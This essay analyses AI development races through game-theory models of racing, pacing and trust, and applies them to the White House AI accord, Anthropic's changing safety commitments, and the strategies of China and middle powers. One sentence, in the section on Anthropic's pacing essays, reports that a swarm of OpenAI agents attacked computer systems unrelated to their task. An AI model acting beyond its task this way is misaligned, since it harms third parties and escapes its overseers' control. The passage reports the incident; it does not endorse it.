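This result depends on the danger ending when development ends. The first version of Fudenberg and Koh's paper also considers a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped improving it. In that case, stopping only prevents the risk from rising further. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and each year of development adds 2 percentage points to the yearly risk. If that risk is now 10%, a company should stop once another year would add less than about 13% to its profits. If the risk is already 35%, it should continue until another year would add less than 5%. A higher risk can therefore make the race longer, because a company already in severe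 danger has less expected future profit to lose.

### When a rival's stop is hard to see

Now suppose a company learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. In the meantime, the company that stopped loses customers and still faces the hazard. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, taking a year as the unit of time, the interest rate is 10% and a continuing race ends in disaster after one year on average. A company's profits grow at a rate of 50% a year from its own progress and shrink at 25% a year from its rival's. Their formulas give these values, in years of current profit:

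| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the company follows when it notices, after a year on average | 6.9 |
| The company stops now, and the rival follows when it notices, after a year on average | 4.7 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 |
| The company stops now, and the rival never notices | 0.7 |

Each company would rather slow down second than first, so each has a reason to hold out. Economists call this a war of attrition. It doesn't last long if each company can quickly detect what its rivals are doing, because holding out then gains little and every extra month of racing is dangerous.

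Slower detection makes stopping first less attractive. In this example, the value of stopping first falls to 1.2 if the rival takes 15 years on average to notice. With any longer delay, a company that expects its rival to keep racing does best to keep racing too. If both companies expect this, neither stops and disaster is certain. Stopping together would still be stable, and far better for both, if each expected the other to stop.

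Fifteen years is probably much longer than a company would need to notice that its rival had released nothing new. The limit is so high because the race is so deadly that even a small chance of a timely response makes stopping worthwhile. If a disaster took 1.8 years on average instead of one, the limit would fall to six years, which is probably still more than enough time to notice. Slow detection alone seems unlikely to keep an AI race going forever between two companies that each know the other is sensible.

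### How much trust is enough?

Doubts about the rival are a bigger obstacle to slowing down together. Suppose each company thinks its rival may be unwilling to stop under any circumstances. A company's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being willing to stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas divide trust into three zones.

If trust is below about 9%, both companies race forever, even if both are willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, two willing companies may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile whenever the rival seems likely to hold out, so endless racing becomes rarer as trust rises. At 50% trust, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most 4.4%.

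Such low trust is enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. In a less deadly race, the companies would have less to gain from risking a stop.

Faster detection can also make it harder for companies to stop together. Suppose trust is 8.3%. If detecting a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average, two willing companies can still agree to stop on the same day. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would do better to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, proof arrives quickly enough that a company does better by stopping first. A moderately fast scheme for verifying a pause could therefore be worse than a slow one, but in this example that happens only when trust is between about 7% and 12%.

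### Choosing a speed

A company can slow down or pause without stopping for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models two companies that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, slower than full speed, and sets a safety threshold that rises over time. The companies face a shared hazard only while the most advanced technology is above this threshold.

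Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing strategy for this race. A company that is behind races until it draws level, which endangers nobody because only the most advanced technology creates the hazard. The leader waits for it, either by rising no faster than the safety threshold or, if it is already above the threshold, by pausing. Once the companies are level, both keep to the threshold. However, if the leader is too far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

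A laggard that follows this strategy goes all in for a while and then chooses not to overtake. The leader gives up its lead, which Trump said the United States must never do. The leader gains from this only if the laggard slows down once it catches up. In one of the paper's examples, the leader waited but its rival kept racing after catching up, and the leader ended up with 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

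Whether companies can keep to such a strategy depends on two cutoffs for the hazard:

lower cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × (own gain − harm from rival)

upper cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × own gain

Suppose a year at full speed raises a company's own profits by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace, they grow by 5%. Pacing therefore lowers each company's growth by 5 percentage points a year, which is the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff, 15%, is the growth a leader would lose by pacing while its rival kept racing. The next table assumes an interest rate of 12% and a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold. Values are again in years of current profit.

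| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14.3 | 20 | Only racing |
| 10% | 14.3 | 8.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 14.3 | 4.5 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 3%, racing is better for both companies, at least if they count only their own profits. At 10%, both would be much better off pacing, but a company that expects its rival to race whatever happens should race too, which makes this another stag hunt. The companies can hold each other to pacing by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up, and the threat is believable because racing is the best reply to racing. At 20%, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

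Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because companies that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would be 2% and 6%, and a hazard of 10% would rule out endless racing. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could tempt competitors to deploy a risky technology sooner. Here it reduces that temptation, because it lets careful companies move faster.

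Disagreement about the danger can keep competitors from slowing down together, as in the last section's stag hunts. A company that puts the hazard at 3% will race even if the true figure is 10%, and threats won't change its mind, because it prefers a race to an agreement. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers solves this problem.

### Secret progress

A threat to race works only if each company can tell when the other has sped up. AI companies develop models internally before they release them, so their rivals see progress late. In an extension of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed delay. A company could race in secret during that delay. By the time its rival found out and retaliated, the company would have a lead that the rival could never close, even at full speed.

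How much harm this does depends on the hazard. In the example above, pacing works despite any delay if the hazard is 15% or more. It works with delays of up to 7.7 years at 10% and up to 1.4 years at 6%, but at 5% any delay makes it fail. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, which may also be when people disagree most about whether pacing is worthwhile.

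Companies can gain from giving up some of this secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies and track unreleased models. They give METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as an example. A company that plans to pace has a reason to let these evaluators in, because their reports reassure its rivals.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan estimates how much faster AI companies go when they race. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each use 5% of their computing power for safety and choose how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any laboratory destroys what all three have.

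| Case | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

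The common rule sets the research share that would be best for the three laboratories together, ignoring everyone else. It nearly bans research, and progress continues mainly because computing power keeps growing.

To explain the difference, Gan asks how much safer another month's delay would have to make the takeoff before a laboratory accepted it. Gan measures safety by the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Under the common rule, a month's delay has to cut this total by at least 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing laboratory requires a cut of about 8.3 points. The delayed profits again account for 0.25 of these, and another 0.5 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

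In this contest, a laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together. A contest can therefore make companies race hard even when finishing first is far from guaranteeing the prize.

The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which change is made first in the calculation. Removing the prize for speed first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory instead first takes into account the whole hazard from its own research while still competing for the prize, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

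When more laboratories compete, each one races harder because it takes into account a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that the number of laboratories doesn't change the total danger at a given research share. If each new laboratory adds danger, the others may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan computed.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize makes up half of what the laboratories will be worth at the end. Nobody has measured how strongly the prize depends on speed. Gan chose the value that makes racing laboratories spend exactly 50% on research, and acknowledges that this choice largely determines the contest's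 share of the 8.3 points.

The calibration fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 11.8%, because no strength of contest then makes 50% the laboratories' best choice. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, which would be too low for the model, but replies that the risk should be higher if one assumes a full-speed takeoff. The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers. When Gan doubled the length of the racing takeoff to 36 months, the common rule still lengthened it, to 84 months.

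### One laboratory's restraint

Gan also calculated what happens if one of the three laboratories commits to a lower research share and the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one laboratory holds back | Risk if all three do | One laboratory's part of the full reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
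| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan concludes that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. That is true, but one laboratory is a third of this industry, and its restraint achieves almost a third of the reduction that a common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat in response, rather than speeding up and cancelling its restraint.

By Gan's formulas, a laboratory would lose little by restraining itself moderately, even without an agreement. If it alone cut research to 10%, its chance of the prize would fall from 33% to 19%, but its expected payoff would fall by less than 3%, because its owners would also benefit from a 7-percentage-point drop in everyone's risk. Cutting research to 0.06% would reduce its chance of the prize to about 1% and its expected payoff by about a fifth.

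A common rule more than triples the expected payoff of each of the three laboratories. But a laboratory that secretly spent 10% on research while the others kept to 0.06% would raise its own expected payoff by about a further two-thirds, so Gan expects a voluntary pledge to fail. The laboratories in this model set their research share once and can't punish a cheat. The companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can punish cheats, which is why some of their voluntary agreements last. How far Gan's prediction applies to real companies depends on how soon they would catch a cheat.

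Publishing everything would also slow the laboratories in Gan's model to the pace set by the common rule. If each laboratory released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their publications also help foreign rivals, an effect the model omits.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

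On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
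- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no provisions on how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

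Gan expects that the accord won't slow the race, because every laboratory can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't change that.

The audits might still lead companies to spend more on safety. If every laboratory in Gan's model raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would also raise research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk would still fall from 75% to 54%, a bigger reduction than any laboratory can achieve by holding back alone. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%. An accord that doesn't slow anyone down could therefore reduce risk considerably, but this one doesn't specify how much companies should spend on safety.

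The auditors could also tell each company how far its rivals' unreleased models had advanced, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. This would shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But Gan points out that the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results. Companies might exchange some of this information at the regular meetings, though Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Without this information, a company that wants to slow down has little more than its rivals' word that they are doing the same.

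## Applying the checks to a safety-minded AI company

Suppose the people who run a company think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They can stay out of the race, compete under safety limits, or compete without limits. The second option is a partial investment because the company gives up some speed. The all-or-nothing claim implies that the company should choose one of the other two.

Anthropic is the best-documented company in this position. It builds some of the most capable models, and it has warned investors that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In 2026 it publicly changed its view on how far a company should hold back alone.

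### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied whatever rivals did. However, Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't keep to similar limits.

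On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the decision to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

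Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had reached a dangerous level, the US government had been slow to act, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. A RAND report had described the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

That last reason exposes a weakness in the original promise, which was itself all-or-nothing because it required a company that couldn't meet the standard to stop. Partial security is still useful, since a company that can't keep out the best spies can still keep out ordinary criminals. This is a good argument for graded goals but a weaker one for giving up the pause altogether, because some safeguards were within Anthropic's reach. By its own account, Anthropic had introduced its stricter protections against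 chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

The new policy does include promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists them in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
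| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

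A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the pace of AI progress.

The table leaves out a close race against a careless rival, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead in a dangerous industry mainly on the grounds that its own models add little to the danger, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision.

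This gap may already matter. On November 10, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the day before, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet it. But neither promise to delay seems to apply. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. It would also need strong evidence that all of those competitors were careful. Any delay now is therefore probably voluntary.

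### What Anthropic does without a promise

Amodei argued for pacing in two essays. In one, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing course that September: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time making the models safe.

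Anthropic committed itself to only one of the essay's three steps, which was to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, require other people to act.

In November the company went further and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"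 in such a close race.

The loss appears smaller in Gan's model. Based on its estimate of what a year's lead is worth, finishing six weeks late would lower a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize by about two percentage points. The loss could be larger if rivals used those weeks to start a runaway loop.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, compared this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company. That is four to six times as long as the wait his company accepts alone. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, though critics can also call it hypocrisy.

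### Would it be safer to leave?

Suppose two equal rivals will build powerful AI whatever a third company does, with a 20% risk of disaster. The third company can join them with the same total resources, but spend 10% of them on safety. If it wins, its risk is then 10%. The table shows how its entry changes the overall risk, and how much the added competition could raise the rivals' risk before staying out would be better.

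| Decisiveness r | The company's chance of winning | Overall risk if its rivals don't react | Rise in rivals' risk that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 16.9% | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 28.8% | 17.1% | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 22.8% | 17.7% | 3.0 points |

Even in a very decisive race, devoting a modest share of resources to safety doesn't make competing pointless. But a small company can add much less to its rivals' risk before it does more harm than good. If it has a 5% chance of winning, the limit is about half a percentage point.

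If the company competed without limits, its own risk would also be 20%, so joining would leave the world no safer and might make it more dangerous. It might still join to make money or to stop another country from winning, but it could no longer claim that joining made AI safer. A company that enters a race to make AI safer therefore has the least reason of anyone to drop its limits to win.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic makes its rivals more dangerous. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. In Gan's model, a third laboratory raises the risk of disaster from 53% to 75%, far more than a 10% safety share could offset in the example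 above.

However, Gan's laboratories are all equally careful, so the field is no less careful when one of them leaves. If Anthropic closed, its staff and chips would probably end up with its competitors, who already know how to do much of what it does. Leaving now would not undo the acceleration it has caused. The argument against competing was stronger before the company existed, and it remains strong for anyone thinking of founding another.

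Amodei's main reply is that a careful company can make its rivals safer as well as faster, in what he calls a race to the top. Other developers can copy its published methods. He also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. In the example, this influence would have to offset most of whatever danger the company adds by speeding up its rivals. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

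Some critics would not be satisfied even if the calculation favoured Anthropic. On November 18, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement objecting that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, was unsure whether it is moral to build such a technology more safely than the competition. But he argued that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Meeting that standard takes more than a better safety record than OpenAI's. Amodei's proposals for legislation are an attempt to meet it, so one can judge them by how hard the company pushes for rules that would put it at a disadvantage.

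### Safety from second place

After the companies signed the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark appears in a list of nine criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the remark were true, the second-place value would be close to zero for a company that cares mainly about safety, and any limit that made it lose the lead would defeat the limit's purpose.

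Amodei doesn't seem to believe it. He told Calvin that the comment could have been handled better. In a footnote to the November essay, he wrote that the race to the top "still works to some extent", though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. In his reply to Calvin, he stressed being at the frontier, where several companies can be at once.

Anthropic's history also counts against the remark. One of the company's clearest successes was that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index. The other two companies may have had their own reasons for writing such policies, but Anthropic's being second evidently didn't stop them from following.

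A company may still need to reach some threshold of capability below the leader's. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying that year's models to learn about later ones was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If he is right, useful safety research requires a model that can act, plan and deceive. That is a reason to have access to a capable model, but a company some months behind the leader already has one.

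An organisation may not need to own a model to do useful safety research. METR, which builds none of the leading systems, studied a private version of Anthropic's August risk report along with other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought they might already have crossed its warning threshold. This work depends on a frontier developer giving evaluators access, and Anthropic could redact what METR published. Still, the example suggests that the smallest useful investment in safety research is much lower than the cost of training a leading model.

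Influence over the rules may not require a leading model either. The White House invited companies that build powerful AI to sign its accord, which gives them a role that a small laboratory wouldn't get. But Calvin, who had no model, got Amodei to respond publicly at length and admit that some of the nine criticisms were fair.

Second place is still worth a lot to a safety-minded company, as long as the company stays close to the frontier. It keeps customers who pay for its research, models worth studying and some ability to set an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, used Amodei's concession to argue that Anthropic could pursue the race to the top without also racing to superintelligence. That goes a little too far, since a company has to keep up with the frontier to remain near it. But it can accept a delay of some weeks or months without losing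 most of what it competes for.

### What a conditional promise can do

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two equal companies each choose between a 10% safety share and none. The example shows why a company might make its restraint depend on its rival's. Suppose one company can make a binding promise before the other chooses.

| Promise | Rival's best response | Company expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|---|
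| None | No safety spending | 40 | 40 |
| To spend 10% whatever happens | No safety spending | 33.4 | 50.3 |
| To spend 10% if the rival does, and nothing otherwise | 10% | 45 | 45 |

Under the conditional promise, the company is careful only if its rival is too, which gives the rival a reason to be careful and leaves both better off. An unconditional promise would give the rival an advantage even if it weren't careful, while making no promise would give it no reason to be careful. If the two were in a stag hunt, an unconditional promise would be enough, because the rival would prefer to match it.

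The condition protects the company but doesn't make its promise believable. Once the rival has moved its 10% to safety, the company would gain by breaking its word and taking the 50.3. Outside evaluators matter most here because they can tell a rival whether the company has done what it said. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace.

Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If every company promised to be careful once all the others were, they could all keep their promises without doing anything. Anthropic's second clause has this weakness. It also requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single reckless company would release Anthropic from the promise. If each of three competitors had an independent 70% chance of showing that it was careful, all three would do so only about a third of the time.

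Anthropic's June proposal for a pause has even stricter conditions. The company would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. It argued that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A company can make such an offer without expecting to pause if it believes the conditions will never be met. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. The delays Anthropic has since accepted make his view harder to defend, though they are much smaller than a pause.

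OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require, but allows OpenAI to relax them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with such capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

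When a company is uncertain about its rivals, OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place, while Anthropic's appendix leaves the company free to proceed. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so they will usually be uncertain, and OpenAI's wording is stronger on this point. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen. A company could combine the two approaches by starting with a modest delay, extending it if rivals do the same and ending it if they don't.

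### Will the limits hold?

Calvin's list includes the February change, which he described as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. A company that drops one promise as competition increases may drop the next one too. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, but it makes Anthropic's behavior under pressure harder to predict, which matters to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

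Anthropic has also changed the condition that triggers its promises, rewriting its definition of automated AI research in April and again in July. It presented the April edit as a clarification and the July one as a response to problems raised in discussion. The threshold is hard to define. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. A factor of 2 was one of the conditions for crossing the threshold. When a result is this close, small changes in wording can decide whether a promise applies, so an outside body should probably have some say in them.

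There is evidence on the other side. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Mowshowitz accepts that such choices were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company also met one of its nonbinding safety goals, an automated way to find holes in its filters, almost three months early.

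None of this shows what the company would do if it were about to lose its place at the frontier because of a delay. The six-week postponement is the closest case, but investors didn't treat it as a disaster. Parekh notes that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though other news may have played a part. However, rivals may not need much confidence that the company would stop before they are willing to stop themselves. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company should be willing to stop first if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival is willing to stop too.

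### Rules that suit their authors

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's advantage and may also keep out newcomers who can't afford the paperwork. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, leaked in October, deepened these suspicions because it would have overridden parts of state law. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft did not include everything the company hoped to see in law (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

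Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. That is a real concession if Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for the same thing. Altman and Musk also welcomed the call for a slower pace, although a rule that froze the companies' rankings would have left both of them behind Anthropic, so Anthropic's advantage can't fully explain the proposal's appeal. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but governments should be wary of letting any developer draft the terms. OpenAI has made a similar argument, saying that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

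Opponents of pacing often object that it would help China. Amodei takes this seriously and cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason not to stop altogether. He would combine pacing with tighter export controls. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

The objection has much less force against one company's restraint than against a national rule. If Anthropic trains its next model six weeks late, OpenAI and Google carry on, and the American lead over China barely changes. CAISI estimated that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, so if every American company waited six weeks, the delay would use up about a fifth of that lead. Anthropic can't consistently argue that a pause by one company would only hand the lead to its American rivals and also that the same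 pause would significantly help China.

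## Applying the checks to countries behind the frontier

China is close behind the United States in AI, and almost every other country is far behind both. The middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea, France and Britain, are the best placed of the rest. They are rich and technically able, but none has enough money, chips and energy to build frontier AI alone. The all-or-nothing claim implies the same advice for China and the middle powers, although they face very different contests.

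### China's choice of races

Private investors put nearly $286 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's funding, but American companies also outspend Chinese ones. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's 2026 testimony to a congressional committee, reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. China's two main AI chipmakers, Huawei and Cambricon, aimed to make about 1.25 million chips that year, each much weaker than Nvidia's best.

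CAISI's tests put the best Chinese models only six to eight months behind, even though China has been so heavily outspent. If money alone decided the race, the gap would be much larger. Chan attributes the small gap to more efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and distillation, and thinks distillation explains only part of it. Whatever the mix, partial effort has given China a position that would be out of reach if premise 2 were true.

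China has also chosen where to compete. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, an essay by the same author, describes three other races, one of them for efficiency. Many Chinese models use only part of their network for each word and store numbers less precisely to save memory. In the contest models, this lowers the laggard's unit cost, which makes a larger effort worthwhile.

Another race is for users. Most leading Chinese developers give their models away and sell services around them. Users of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now download Chinese models more than American ones, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's models. American companies still earn far more money directly from their models.

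Countries are also racing to put AI into machines. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and the Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The United States still leads in self-driving software.

A small example shows why a laggard might prefer a race with a smaller prize and a weaker leader. Suppose it can enter two raffles in which each ticket costs 1. In the first, the prize is 100 and the leader holds 81 tickets. The laggard does best with 9 tickets, for a 10% chance of winning and an expected gain of 1. In the second, the prize is 40 and the leader holds 10 tickets. The laggard does best with 10 tickets, for an even chance and an expected gain of 10. If it can afford only 8 tickets, it should put all of them into the second raffle. Advice to match the leader or quit leaves out this choice between races.

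In chips, however, China is close to going all in. Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against export controls. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. Heavy spending makes sense here because there is a real threshold. The most advanced chips are very hard to make in quantity without a type of machine China can't buy, and China's own prototype is probably years from commercial use.

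Beijing also seems to expect a long race. When the United States relaxed its export controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, China limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government convinced that the race would be settled within a year or two would probably have bought every chip it could. Limiting imports will look like a mistake if American AI starts improving itself fast enough to make the US lead permanent.

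### Four futures for middle powers

In June 2026, Anthropic offered its most advanced model, Mythos, to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

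*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), starts from this episode. It argues that a middle power's strategy should depend on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. These two factors give four possible worlds, and the last column of the table shows what each implies for a budget.

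| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Where the money should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Into something the leader needs and can't easily replace |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Into guaranteed access, and perhaps a pooled model, since there is time to build one |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Into using AI quickly, with little reason to train a new model |
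| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Into using AI steadily, with cheap or free models |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies stop others from distilling their models, and the United States keeps the best systems for itself and perhaps some allies. A middle power would want its own frontier model most in this world, but would also find it hardest to build one.

Nobody knows which of the four worlds is coming, so Winter-Levy and colleagues favour spending that helps in several of them. They think controlling a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others can't do without, is useful in nearly all of them and most useful in the dangerous ones. They also advise governments to gather information and keep their options open, but not to wait for certainty. Taiwan, for example, would be worse off today if it hadn't invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

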